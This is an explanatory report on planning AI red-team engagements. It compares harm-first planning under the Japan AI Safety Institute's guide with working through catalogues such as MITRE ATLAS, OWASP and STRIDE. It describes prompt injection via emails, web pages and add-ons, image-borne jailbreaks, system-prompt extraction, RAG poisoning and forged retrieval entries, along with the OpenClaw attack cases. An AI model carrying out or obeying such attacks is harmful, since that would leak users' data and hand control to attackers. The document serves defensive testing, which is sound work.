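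Another is to work through a list of kinds of harm. The seven headings in the Japanese red-team guide of March 2025 make it harder to forget fairness while worrying about security, but they only help with harms that are on the list. The headings come from the Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* (2024), which the institute expanded in July 2026 because AI agents had become common. A team that uses the red-team guide should therefore take its headings from the expanded version.

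Microsoft's team examines what a new model can do before anyone has identified a harm, as it did when it built the automated telephone scammer. This can add harms to test for, as well as remove attacks from the plan. The team also works with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines for testing how chatbots treat people in distress, since a security engineer may not recognise a damaging answer.

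All these replies depend on somebody's foresight. Two recommendations from the Japan AI Safety Institute depend on it less. Before a team tries its attack scenarios, it should run a wide range of known attacks against the model, whether or not any scenario calls for them. If testers find a new weakness during the engagement, they should change the scenarios or add to them. Both steps are technique-first. They are probably the best answer to the objection, but a team that relies on them accepts that a list of feared harms is not enough by itself.

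### Harms that sponsors find comfortable

The people who pay for an engagement usually help choose which harms it covers. They may prefer harms they already know how to fix, and managers can keep other subjects out of the plan without lying. For example, a company might be willing to pay for a test of whether strangers can make its chatbot swear, but be less keen to learn whether the chatbot gives customers wrong advice about their debts.

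The methods allow this. Freeman and colleagues say an organisation's decision-makers know best how much damage it could withstand, and ask them to approve the final list of events. That makes sense for a utility that wants to stay in business, but when an email assistant leaks information, much of the harm falls on clients, and a company can withstand a good deal of harm to other people.

Weights can hide the same preference. In the laboratory's example, safety has a weight of 2 and the duration of an outage has a weight of 3. An event whose only effect was to kill someone would score 10 of 70 points, or 14%, while one whose only effect was an outage of more than a month would score 15, or 21%. Freeman and colleagues say that an organisation whose main concern is safety can raise that weight to 3, but that would only make the two scores equal.

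These methods include some safeguards. The laboratory combines the organisation's view with that of an attacker, who has no reason to choose a target the organisation is comfortable with. The Japanese procedure requires the group to describe the harm to end users as well as to the business, and the leader to record why each scenario is included or excluded. Freeman and colleagues tell teams to keep the reasoning behind every score and to discuss outlying scores when members disagree.

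A record of the harms the group considered and rejected changes little unless somebody outside the organisation can read it. If the report includes that record, a client or regulator can ask why debt advice is missing. A team that depends on the sponsor for its next contract may also avoid raising the subject, and neither scoring system can correct for a harm that nobody wrote down.

### Guesses about feasibility

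Planners also have to guess which attacks could work before trying them, and one of Microsoft's operations shows how easily such guesses could go wrong. The team tested a model that accepts both pictures and text. The model usually refused to help with illegal activities when asked in text, but often complied when the team put the instructions on an image. The team learned this only after trying a variety of techniques. A planner who had judged the model by its answers to text would have rated the attack as too difficult.

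A team can also overestimate how easy a model is to misuse. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the Phi-3.5 models' refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, even though developers had done the safety training only in English. They don't know whether this holds for languages with less training text.

A quick trial is often the easiest remedy. Before ruling out encoded attacks on a small model, a tester can send it a few harmless sentences in base64 and ask what they mean. If the model can't decode any of them, an encoded attack is very unlikely to work. Trying the attack itself a few times is less informative because a rare success is easy to miss.

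The wide scan of known attacks in the Japanese procedure also gives the team evidence, so afterwards the team can rescore its scenarios with less guesswork. But the institute warns that automated tools report many false successes, so an expert has to check the promising ones by hand.

Feasibility scores can also change over time. The Japanese levels measure how much an attacker needs to know, and AI tools can now supply some of that knowledge. The institute notes that AI agents sometimes find attack routes that experts had not considered. An attack that warranted a 1 for feasibility in March 2025 may warrant a 2 or a 3 today, so a team that reuses an old plan should redo the feasibility scores first. Impact scores should need less revision as long as the system has the same data and permissions, which is another reason to choose harms before considering feasibility, as the Idaho laboratory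 does.

### Models with no fixed use

Impact-first planning is hardest for a company that releases a general-purpose model, because the company can't say where people will use it. Customers may use the model for fiction, patient records or something nobody has thought of.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tell red teams to consider settings where people are likely to deploy a model, as well as those where they already do. A developer could pick a few plausible, high-stakes uses, build a simple version of each and test those. For example, it could connect the model to invented patient records and look for leaks or dangerous errors. The findings would depend on how closely the imitation matched the products that hospitals eventually bought, including their filters and permissions.

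Some harms depend less on the application. If a model can give expert help with a biological weapon, the danger is much the same in any application that lets a user ask for that help and doesn't filter the answer. The developer can start from that harm, ask whether the model can supply enough knowledge to cause it, and work backwards from there. The developer can't do this for a leak of patient records, because the model has no patient records until somebody connects it to them.

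Microsoft tested its Phi-3 models for a wide variety of harms and scenarios over several rounds, repairing the models after each one. That is a sensible way to prepare a model for unknown uses, but it is closer to working through a broad list than to tracing paths back from a few feared disasters. Whoever builds a product on the model still has to plan back from the disasters they fear, so the company behind the email assistant can't take its list of harms from the model's developer.

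## Planning from a catalogue of attack methods, step by step

A company that can't predict where people will use its model can still learn how people attack models, because others have documented the methods. A technique-first planner who works through a catalogue of these methods may find a weakness without having foreseen the disaster it could cause. But the results depend heavily on what the catalogue contains and how the team measures its progress through it.

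### How MITRE ATLAS is built

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, publishes ATLAS, the Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence Systems. MITRE modelled it on ATT&CK, its older catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks.

ATLAS is laid out as a matrix. Each column is a tactic, the attacker's purpose at one stage, such as gaining first access or getting stolen data out. The techniques that serve each tactic are listed below it, and some have sub-techniques. For example, LLM Prompt Injection has separate entries for direct, indirect and triggered injection, the last of which takes effect only after a later event.

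According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a guide for security analysts, 14 of the 16 ATLAS tactics come from ATT&CK. The two unique to ATLAS are AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging. The first covers the ways an attacker can reach a model, from sending it questions to holding a full copy. The second covers preparation, such as training a substitute model to practise on.

ATLAS also links techniques to mitigations, which are general defensive measures. A technique can have several mitigations, each of which may also counter other techniques. Case studies describe whole attacks as a sequence of techniques. In one from 2020, Microsoft's red team queried an internal model until the team could build a working copy. They found inputs that the copy mishandled, then used them to make the real model approve computing resources it should have refused. A MITRE fact sheet cites another case,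 an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, with losses of more than $77 million.

In the release notes for September 2025, MITRE's *Updates* (2025), a maturity label appears for the first time. It has three levels:

- **Feasible:** the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated:** it has worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system.
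- **Realized:** a real attacker has used it in a real incident.

The label helps in judging whether a plausible actor would try an attack, since at least one attacker has already tried any technique labelled realized. It doesn't show whether the technique would work on the system under test. A low label may also be out of date, because companies have good reasons not to publicise attacks on themselves.

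The number of techniques in ATLAS has more than tripled since its website opened in 2021, when MITRE (2021) counted 30. MITRE's data file for May 2026 lists 16 tactics and 101 techniques (*MITRE ATLAS*). The figures for November 2025 come from Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, which cites MITRE's change log, and the last two figures for May 2026 come from CyberDefenders.

| Release | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
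|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| September 2025 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 | 101 | about 70 | 57 |

EC-Council, a training organisation, also counts 35 mitigations. The 18 techniques that MITRE added in autumn 2025 probably reflect a push to document attacks on agents more than a surge of new methods from attackers. In *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report that MITRE has moved to monthly releases, so a plan should state which release it used.

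### Striking out techniques and writing test cases

The planner first removes techniques that cannot occur on the target. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) imitated known hacking groups on a test network of Linux and Windows machines. It excluded techniques that needed a phone, a cloud service, an industrial controller or a Mac, because the network had none.

By the same reasoning, nobody can poison the email assistant's memory if it keeps none between sessions.

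Some techniques are possible, but the team can't test them. If a supplier trained the model, somebody may have poisoned the training data, and the team may have no way to check. The team should mark this technique "not tested" rather than "not applicable", which would lead the owner to think the danger doesn't exist. ATLAS also includes steps attackers take away from the target, such as searching technical databases or acquiring servers. These belong in the team's preparation, because the email assistant's defenses can't stop them.

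Each remaining technique needs test cases, since a technique is too general to run directly. A test case specifies the point of entry, the kind of input, the number of repeats and what counts as success. An indirect injection might reach the email assistant through the body of a message, an attachment, a calendar invitation or a quoted reply. If the team tries three styles of instruction in each of these four places, this sub-technique needs 12 test cases.

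Antonia Feffer, who leads detection engineering at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, calls each distinct way of carrying out a technique an "implementation" (*Beyond the Heatmap*, 2026). In her example, an attacker can schedule a task on a Windows computer through a scripting tool, through the command line or by changing the system registry directly. The result is the same, but defenders have different chances to notice each method.

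SpecterOps' *Part 13* (2024) makes a related point about detection rules. If two hacking tools do the same thing and a rule catches only one, the rule depends on details of that tool. A filter for prompt injection can have the same fault, and a team that tried only one wording wouldn't notice it.

### Running the tests

Testing forty techniques with five test cases each, and running each case 25 times, takes 5,000 attempts, or about four weeks' work by hand. A program that took ten seconds per attempt would finish in about 14 hours.

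*Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) lists PyRIT, Garak, Promptfoo and Meta's CyberSecEval among the most widely adopted tools. Microsoft's PyRIT supports attacks over several turns of a conversation and handles text, audio, images and video. Testers assemble their own workflow from parts, including one that converts each attack into another form and one that scores the answers. NVIDIA's Garak instead offers dozens of categories of ready-made probes, including some for bias and invented facts, and grades the answers automatically.

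*BlackIce* (2025) describes a toolkit that packages several open-source tools. The toolkit's developers checked for gaps by mapping the tools' capabilities to ATLAS and a framework from the data company Databricks. Such a map shows which framework entries a team has a tool for, but not how good the tool's attacks are.

MITRE has begun to turn its entries into scripts. Cunningham and Dotter describe playbooks for imitating attacks, and the first playbooks cover prompt injection against an organisation's chatbot. The team can change the model and rerun the same playbook.

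Automated tools mostly look for kinds of failure that somebody has already described. NVIDIA treats one such tool, Garak, as a highest-priority check before it releases a model. Even so, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company 0% for open-ended red teaming by outsiders. That criterion called for qualified experts to look for risks that nobody had considered, so cataloguing more examples of known vulnerabilities didn't count.

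### Filling in the coverage table

The team now records what it has tried. The basic formula is

technique coverage = techniques tested ÷ techniques that apply

Here is part of a table for the email assistant, with invented results:

| ATLAS entry | Status | Test cases run | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Prompt Injection: Direct | Tested | 6 of 6 | 30 of 150 |
| LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | Tested | 3 of 12 | 2 of 75 |
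| Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation | Tested | 1 of 4 | 0 of 25 |
| Poison Training Data | Not tested, supplier's model | none | none |
| AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory | Not applicable, no memory | none | none |

The team has tested three of the four entries that apply, so its coverage is 75%. If it marked the supplier's training data "not applicable", coverage would rise to 100% without further testing. If it instead counted test cases for the three entries it tested, coverage would be 10 of 22, or 45%. All three figures describe the same work, so a reader needs to know which entries the team marked "not applicable" and why.

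Reported coverage also depends on whether the team tracks techniques or sub-techniques. A team that tried only direct injection could tick the parent entry, LLM Prompt Injection, and report it as fully covered. In the email assistant example, that team would not have tested the scammer's message.

Antonia Feffer found a similar problem in the colour-coded charts that companies use to show which ATT&CK techniques they can detect. Two companies may both colour a technique green even though one can detect far more ways of doing it. She proposes counting implementations, so that a company that can detect two of eight known ways reports 2/8. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also reports a case study, based on the behaviour of the hacking group Volt Typhoon, in which high technique coverage could hide such gaps. Feffer's measure is for defenders, but a red team can also use it to report the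 fraction of known implementations it has run.

The lack of successes in the exfiltration row is only weak evidence that the assistant resists the technique, since an attack that works 1% of the time has a 78% chance of failing in all 25 attempts.

### Why equal weights mislead

The simple formula gives every technique the same weight. Suppose ten techniques apply to the email assistant. Indirect prompt injection has an expected loss of $182,000, and the other nine have $2,000 each, for a total of $200,000. A team that tests those nine and skips the injection reports 90% coverage but has examined only 9% of the expected loss.

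A weighted formula removes this distortion:

weighted coverage = sum of (weight × share of test cases run) ÷ sum of weights

If the team runs every test case for the nine small techniques and 3 of the 12 for the injection, the simple formula gives 100%. Weighting by expected loss gives ($18,000 + 0.25 × $182,000) ÷ $200,000, or about 32%.

To choose those weights, the planner has to estimate harm before the tests begin, so a weighted plan is already partly impact-first. Some teams use substitutes that need no estimate of harm. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) sorts 333 ATT&CK techniques into three tiers. A technique enters the top tier if at least ten entities in the data had used it, if at least six had and ATT&CK lists no more than two data sources for detecting it, or if it is linked to certain flaws used by ransomware. These rules favour attacks that are common or hard to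 detect, but they don't measure how much harm an attack would do to a particular hospital.

Catalogue entries would still overlap even if their weights were perfect. *SoK* (2026) compared ATLAS with its own scheme for prompt injection and found that many related entries fell outside the scheme because they described the injection's route or the attacker's goal rather than the injection itself. For example, an email that makes the assistant send out a client's file involves both indirect injection and exfiltration through a tool. The team can tick both entries for this one attack, and may count the same loss twice if it weights them separately.

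### Assigning severity

The team now works out what harm each success could cause on the deployed system. In the table above, direct injection worked in 20% of attempts and indirect injection in under 3%. If the direct attacks only made the assistant insult its user, while the indirect ones sent out clients' mail, indirect injection deserves the higher severity rating.

The team can't tell from the ATLAS entries alone which weaknesses are serious. It needs the same facts as an impact-first planner: what data the system holds, what it can do and who would be harmed. But it gathers them later, after spending as much time on minor weaknesses as on serious ones.

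The links to mitigations are more useful at this stage, since they suggest what the owner could do. But *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) points out that ATLAS mitigations are abstract, and someone has to decide what evidence would show that a real system has implemented one. One mitigation is to restrict an agent's use of tools on untrusted data. For the email assistant, that could mean disabling the send function whenever the model has just read a message from outside the company.

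### OWASP's lists and STRIDE

Other catalogues divide the same dangers differently. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a top ten for language-model applications. The 2025 edition begins with prompt injection and sensitive information disclosure, and also lists excessive agency, meaning that an application can do more than its job requires. A separate top ten for agentic applications, from December 2025, includes goal hijacking, tool misuse and failures that cascade from one agent to another.

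An OWASP entry usually names a weakness or a risk, while an ATLAS technique names something the attacker does. From the OWASP entry "Excessive agency", a system's owner can tell that the fix is to remove permissions, but a tester still has to work out an attack. Teams can use both. The testing company ConstantX works through another OWASP list to check that it has considered all 17 attack classes, then adds ATLAS labels to show the stage of the attack.

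STRIDE is a much older list, drawn up by Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg at Microsoft in 1999. Its letters stand for six types of threat: spoofing (pretending to be somebody else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove it), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. The planner draws a diagram of the system and considers each part in turn. In the usual version, all six threats apply to a running program, spoofing and repudiation apply to people outside the system, and tampering, information disclosure and denial of service apply to stored data and data in transit.

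A simple diagram of the email assistant might have two outsiders (the sender and the user), one program, one mail store and three flows of data between them. That gives two questions for each outsider, six for the program, three for the mail store and three for each flow, or 22 in total. One is whether someone could tamper with text on its way from the mail store to the assistant.

| List | What an entry names | Entries | Where the scammer's email fits |
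|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS, May 2026 | A method of attack | 101 techniques | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect |
| OWASP, language-model applications | A weakness or risk | 10 | Prompt injection, then excessive agency |
| OWASP, agentic applications | A weakness or risk in an agent | 10 | Agent goal hijack |
| STRIDE | A type of threat to one part of a system | 6 | Spoofing, then information disclosure |

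STRIDE makes the planner look at the actual system, including parts that have nothing to do with AI. But its six threat types are so general that planners can disagree about where an injection belongs. The scammer's text passes for the user's instructions, which looks like spoofing. It also gives the scammer powers that only the user should have, which is elevation of privilege. A planner who had never heard of prompt injection might not think of it from either heading.

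*Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, from the developers of the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, uses ATLAS with data-flow diagrams. It covers the agent itself, the gateway that handles logins, the connections to messaging services and the marketplace for add-ons. The diagrams show where an attack could enter, and ATLAS lists techniques an attacker might use there.

### How catalogues grow

OpenClaw also shows how quickly a catalogue's publishers can react. It launched in January 2026, and according to Microsoft, more than 1,800 exposed installations were leaking keys and passwords within the first week. In its *OpenClaw Investigation* of 9 February, MITRE (2026) analysed four cases:

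- **25 January:** A researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet, read the stored passwords for other services and took over the environment in which the agent ran.
- **26 January:** Researchers published a poisoned add-on and exploited flaws that made it look trustworthy. It reached more than 4,000 downloads in an hour.
- **1 February:** A researcher showed that one click on a malicious link could give an attacker control of the user's computer.
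- **3 February:** Researchers at the security firm HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page. These led the agent to run a script that planted lasting instructions, so the attacker could go on sending it commands.

MITRE matched the attacks to ATLAS tactics and techniques and reported seven new techniques. It also graphed the attack paths to see which techniques recurred. Sundar (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques*, calls the recurring techniques choke points that attackers rely on. They included prompt injection, use of the agent's tools and changes to its configuration.

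Frequency and maturity are weak evidence here, although MITRE suggests using frequency to set priorities and maturity as a stand-in for real-world likelihood. Security researchers carried out all four attacks, so the graph shows what researchers chose to demonstrate in ten days. The maturity label is also little help in ranking the techniques, since most of those in MITRE's table are "demonstrated".

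The table also shows how easily entries overlap. MITRE explains three techniques the same way, saying that web search results, messages and add-ons can carry instructions that the agent executes. A team that confirmed this weakness could count all three techniques as covered. The table lists the mitigation for three other techniques, including changes to the agent's configuration, as "Still Under Investigation", so a team that demonstrated one of them would have had to devise its own mitigation advice.

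Microsoft revised its list of agent failures more slowly. The first version, from April 2025, relied largely on interviews, threat modelling with other companies and Microsoft's own early experience. It included new failures, such as one agent impersonating another, and old ones that agents make worse, such as instructions hidden in outside content. In June 2026, after a year of engagements, Microsoft added seven categories:

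- **Agentic supply chain compromise:** a component from outside, such as an add-on or prompt template, contains instructions that change the agent's behaviour.
- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent towards a different goal.
- **Inter-agent trust escalation:** a compromised agent lies about its identity or permissions, and the agent in charge doesn't check.
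- **Visual attacks on computer-use agents:** something on the screen looks harmless to a person but carries instructions for an agent that operates the computer.
- **Session context contamination:** misleading material from early in a session biases later steps.
- **Abuse of plug-in protocols:** an attacker exploits the standard ways of connecting agents to tools, for example by poisoning a tool's description.
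- **Capability disclosure:** the agent reveals its tools, the structure of its instructions or the rules for when it must ask a person.

In Microsoft's view, revealing a chatbot's instructions is mostly embarrassing, but details of an agent's tools can help an attacker plan the next step. The leaked function names in the earlier attack chain were useful for the same reason.

Microsoft reports that the year's engagements confirmed some of its predictions, falsified others and revealed failures it had not anticipated. Evidence from engagements is a better basis for a catalogue than interviews alone. The announcement describes the additions but does not name any falsified predictions. Naming them would help planners who are short of time decide which old categories to spend less time on.

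### What a catalogue does well

Technique-first engagements are easier to repeat than impact-first ones, because a different group starting from its fears might list different disasters. If a technique-first plan records the catalogue release, the test cases, the number of repeats and the judge, a second team can run the same tests and see whether it gets similar results.

A shared vocabulary helps the people who read the results, because a supplier and a customer can look up the same ATLAS entry instead of arguing over what "data leakage" means. The software consultancy Thoughtworks reports in *MITRE ATLAS* (2026) that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or reduce them to a box-ticking exercise. A coverage table can also become a box-ticking exercise, especially if the sponsor rewards a high percentage.

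Catalogues also let a team compare results over time, but percentages alone can mislead because the catalogue itself changes. Suppose a team tests 30 of 40 applicable techniques in January, and by June MITRE has added ten more that apply. The same tests now cover 30 of 50, so coverage falls from 75% to 60% although neither the system nor the tests have changed. Categories can change too. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records that ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic was split into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026. To see whether the system has improved, a team should rerun the old tests under the old release and report any new techniques separately.

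Software can do part of the planning. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* builds its rules from the links between techniques and mitigations in ATLAS, so users can regenerate them when MITRE publishes a new release. The paper argues that handwritten rules work for a small set, but become hard to maintain and make the set's coverage hard to justify.

### Lag and missing context

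A catalogue can contain only attack methods that somebody has already found and written down. MITRE took 15 days from the first OpenClaw case to its report, which is fast, but the exposed installations were leaking passwords in the meantime. Microsoft took 14 months to add its seven categories.

But new products don't always need new entries. At least five techniques in MITRE's OpenClaw table, including context poisoning and theft of credentials from an agent's configuration, were already in the September 2025 release. A team using that release could have tested for them on the day OpenClaw came out.

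There is similar evidence about attacks on ordinary networks. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports numerous incidents in which attackers used AI agents to automate their work. The agents made attacks faster and more numerous, but CISA says they did not change the techniques or the vulnerabilities that attackers target. This answers the objection that a catalogue like ATT&CK lags behind new attacks. It is less reassuring for attacks on AI systems themselves, where new abilities, such as operating a computer through its screen, have given attackers new ways in.

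Entries also lack context, since an ATLAS technique has to fit many systems. The planner can add context with a system diagram, as the OpenClaw developers do, or by weighting the entries. Both require local knowledge, so the method takes more effort as it becomes more relevant.

### Chains of steps

A team that tests techniques one at a time can test every entry in the catalogue and still miss an attack that combines them. PromptRiskDB's *OpenClaw Command & Control via Prompt Injection*, a copy of the ATLAS case study of HiddenLayer's attack, describes an 18-step chain that uses 17 techniques, and testing each technique separately would not show how dangerous the chain is.

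A team cannot test every combination. Forty techniques give 1,560 ordered pairs and 59,280 ordered sequences of three, before counting test cases or repetitions.

Some attack chains also span more than one catalogue. *AI-Native Closed-Loop Security for 6G-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how an attacker might enter through an office network, move to another machine, blind an AI detector and then damage physical equipment. The paper combines ATLAS with two parts of ATT&CK because no single matrix covered the whole attack. The gap is narrowing, since ATT&CK's October 2026 release adds AI-focused techniques to its 227-technique matrix for company networks (MITRE, *Updates*, 2026).

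It is best to start from attack chains that have already worked. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) recommends linking ATLAS techniques into a sequence and using ATT&CK for the surrounding steps, such as using stolen passwords. A planner can take a sequence from an ATLAS case study and replace any step that doesn't fit the target. The plan is still technique-first and is far more realistic, though this method favours attacks that resemble old ones. To choose among new chains, the planner needs to name the impact a chain should lead to.

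### Harms with no attacker

ATLAS and STRIDE are of little help in finding harms that involve no attacker. The image generator drew gender stereotypes in response to ordinary requests, and the bereaved user of a chatbot wants comfort. A planner who works only from attack techniques can test every technique in the catalogue without testing for stereotypes or for harm to bereaved users.

One reply is to use a broader list. OWASP's top ten for language-model applications includes misinformation, which can occur without an attacker, and Garak has probes for bias. These additions help with failures that are common across products, but are less likely to help with a failure that depends on one company's business, such as an email assistant that leaves polite complaints out of its summaries. A probe for invented facts wouldn't find this omission, since every sentence in the summary could be true.

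## Both plans drawn up for one document chatbot

The Japan AI Safety Institute published the planning sheets from the engagement behind its guide. The sheets show how one group of planners chose its tests, in enough detail to draw up a technique-first plan for the same target.

The target was a chatbot that an organisation's staff use for security work. It uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which an application searches a store of internal documents and passes the matches to a language model, which uses them to write an answer. In its final report, a supplement to the Japanese edition of Japan AISI's guide (*AIセーフティに関するレッドチーミング手法ガイド*, 2025), the team names in-house know-how and personal information as the assets to protect.

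The team fitted its safety requirements to these users. Security staff sometimes need to read about hacking, so the chatbot should answer questions about it, but it should refuse to help with chemical or nuclear weapons. Customers never receive the answers directly, so the team set low requirements for fairness and for high-risk use. It greyed out both headings on its worksheet, although planners should cover all seven headings under the main guide.

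### Seven scenarios and their scores

| | Risk scenario | Impact | Feasibility | Overall | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-1 | A malicious prompt makes the chatbot leak confidential information or misbehave | High | High | High | Adopted |
| R-2 | Someone puts false data in the document store, and the chatbot gives wrong or biased answers | High | Medium | High | Adopted |
| R-3 | A denial-of-service attack slows or stops the chatbot and runs up its costs | High | Medium to high | High | Adopted |
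| R-4 | Improper input produces discriminatory or false answers | Medium | Medium | Medium to high | Adopted |
| R-5 | The chatbot's access rights differ from the user's, so the user can read a restricted document | High | Medium to high, cut to low | High, cut to medium to low | Shelved |
| R-6 | An administrator uploads a document that users aren't allowed to see | High | High | High | Adopted |
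| R-7 | Garbled or mistaken input makes the answers unstable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Adopted |

Two of the overall ratings don't match the institute's sample grid, which adds the two scores. R-4 and R-5 both total 4, which is medium on the grid. The team rated R-4 "medium to high", which made no difference because its rule was to adopt every scenario rated medium or above. It rated R-5 "medium to low" and shelved it, though it would have adopted the scenario under the grid's rating.

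The team lowered R-5's feasibility rating because nobody managed access rights in the test environment. If every employee can read everything in the store, the chatbot has no restrictions to bypass. That is a sensible reason to skip the test, but "low feasibility" misleadingly suggests that the attack is difficult rather than impossible. "Not applicable" would be clearer and would remind the owner to reassess R-5 when the system changes. The team's final report recommends access controls graded by confidentiality. Once the owner adds them, the chatbot's rights can differ from a user's, and R-5 becomes possible.

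### What the engagement found

For each risk scenario, the team wrote three attack scenarios, one each for the input checks, the model and the output checks. It broke these 21 attack scenarios into 70 procedures and ran 61 of them as written. The other nine probably belonged to R-5. The team also ran 12 modified procedures and 27 new ones.

Seven of these 100 procedures worked or may have worked. Four were procedures the team had written in advance (7% of those), one was a modified procedure (8% of those) and two were new (7% of those). Improvised tests therefore did about as well as planned ones, though the numbers are too small to show a real difference. Japan AISI adds that the team looked for signs of weakness and didn't always prove that an attack would succeed.

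The team grouped the seven results into three weaknesses:

| Weakness | Procedures that revealed it | Rating after testing |
|---|---|---|
| Users can override the chatbot's instructions | Two for R-4 (harmful answers), one new | Medium |
| The chatbot doesn't filter out confidential documents | Two for R-6 (wrong upload), one for R-2 (false data) | Medium |
| The chatbot may reveal its system prompt | One new | Low |

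None of the planned procedures for R-1 appears among the successes, although the team had rated both its impact and its feasibility as high.

### The guide's example is already a mixture

The institute's plan is the more impact-first of the two, but not purely. The planners consult a source such as the OWASP list for areas of concern as well as attack techniques, so that source influences the scenarios before anyone scores a harm.

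R-6 fits awkwardly into a worksheet designed for attacks. The team had to enter system administrators in the attacker column, and it rated the "feasibility of the attack" as high because an administrator could easily make the mistake.

Even the decision to shelve R-5 resembles technique-first planning. The team rated the harm's impact as high but dropped the scenario because it could not occur on this target. However, the team also estimated damage to the business and its users, and used those estimates to choose what to test. A planner who only worked through OWASP's list would have had no reason to estimate damage before testing.

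### A technique-first plan for the same chatbot

The technique-first plan described here is invented for comparison. The institute did not draw it up, and nobody has run it.

Researchers at BUBT, a university in Bangladesh, planned a test of a document-reading assistant this way. They asked which ATLAS tactics applied to a system that takes in outside content and acts on it, chose indirect prompt injection, and based what they built and tested on that choice.

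For the staff chatbot, the planner first strikes out techniques that make an agent act through tools, because the chatbot's answers go to a person and not to another program. Poisoned training data stays on the list as "not tested". The Japan AI Safety Institute warns that a red team would find it hard to detect. The planner then chooses twelve ATLAS entries to test. Several of them deal specifically with RAG:

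- **RAG Poisoning:** an attacker puts manipulated documents where the system will index them, as MITRE D3FEND's *RAG Poisoning* explains. D3FEND is a MITRE catalogue of defences that also reproduces ATLAS entries.
- **Retrieval Content Crafting:** the attacker writes content that users' questions will bring up and that will mislead them. MITRE D3FEND's *Retrieval Content Crafting* notes that this exploits users' trust in the system.
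- **RAG Databases:** the attacker simply asks the chatbot to retrieve internal documents. According to MITRE D3FEND's *RAG Databases*, the store can hold most of an organisation's documents.

The next table matches all twelve entries to the seven scenarios. The matches are judgement calls, since one attack can involve several entries.

| Risk scenario | ATLAS entries in the invented plan | Which plan tests it |
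|---|---|---|
| R-1, malicious prompt | LLM Prompt Injection: Direct; LLM Prompt Obfuscation; Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | Both |
| R-2, false data in the store | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect; RAG Poisoning; Retrieval Content Crafting | Both |
| R-3, denial of service | Denial of AI Service | Both |
| R-4, harmful answers | LLM Jailbreak | Both |
| R-5, mismatched access rights | Data from AI Services: RAG Databases | Technique-first only |
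| R-6, wrong upload | No direct match | Impact-first only |
| R-7, garbled input | No direct match | Impact-first only |
| None | Extract LLM System Prompt | Technique-first only |
| None | Gather RAG-Indexed Targets | Technique-first only |
| None | False RAG Entry Injection | Technique-first only |
| None | RAG Credential Harvesting | Technique-first only |

The technique-first planner keeps a test for R-5 because MITRE D3FEND's *Data from AI Services* describes the same danger, which is that an agent may have access to data its users can't reach directly. The test would find no mismatch on this chatbot, but it would already be in the plan when the owner added access rights.

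### What the list of attacks misses

An administrator who uploads the wrong file isn't attacking anything, so a planner working from a list of attacks has little reason to consider that mistake. The second edition of Japan AISI's own list, *AIシステムに対する既知の攻撃と影響* (2026), has the same limit because it covers attacks that interfere with a model's training or operation, or that exploit or tamper with its inputs and outputs.

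The closest ATLAS entry is *RAG Credential Harvesting*, in which an attacker uses the chatbot to find credentials in accidentally indexed internal documents. A careful planner might think to look for salary files there too, but the entry only describes a search for credentials.

The technique-first team could still find the weakness by luck. Its RAG Databases test involves much the same requests as the two R-6 procedures that worked, which asked for documents that looked confidential. But the institute's team had assumed that the store contained a misfiled confidential document and a contaminated one, so that there would be something to find. A technique-first team without that set-up might search a store with no misfiled documents and record a failed attack, even though the chatbot would have handed one over if it had been there.

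The R-6 results indicate that the chatbot will show a misfiled document to a user who asks, but they don't measure how often administrators misfile documents, which is what the team's high feasibility score was about. The owner could search the store for files marked "confidential" or "internal only" to find out without attacking anything. The team recommends a similar check whenever somebody adds a document.

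Garbled input can also occur by accident, as when an employee pastes in a damaged file. ATLAS might lead a planner to flood the chatbot with junk, but not to consider such accidents. This omission seems to have mattered less, since none of the seven successes was an R-7 procedure.

### What the scenarios miss

None of the seven scenarios mentions the system prompt, although the guide's table of typical attacks includes prompt leaking. Three of the institute's staff also list it, as "prompt stealing", in their catalogue, *Securing AI Systems* (Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu, 2025). The red team tested for it only in a procedure added during the engagement, and that test may have exposed part of the prompt.

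A technique-first planner would have included that test from the start. But the team rated the finding's impact and feasibility as low and concluded that the current system needed no fix.

The technique-first plan also includes three steps that are not named in any scenario. One is MITRE D3FEND's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets*, in which an attacker uses public documentation or the system's answers to work out which sources the system reads. This does no harm alone, but the attacker then knows where to plant a false document.

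An attacker can also write part of a document so that the model mistakes it for a separate search result, perhaps by giving it an invented title, author and date. MITRE D3FEND's *False RAG Entry Injection* warns that this bypasses tools that monitor the data, and that nobody can delete the false document directly. The institute's scenario about false data covers the resulting harm, but a team could test that scenario thoroughly with ordinary false documents without trying this method. A defence that checks the author of each stored file could pass the team's tests and still miss this kind of forged result.

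Credential harvesting may be the most serious of these omissions. If the store contains a working password, an attacker could use it to get into another system and do damage there. R-1 mentions "confidential information", which includes passwords, but nothing in the scenario would prompt a tester to look for them.

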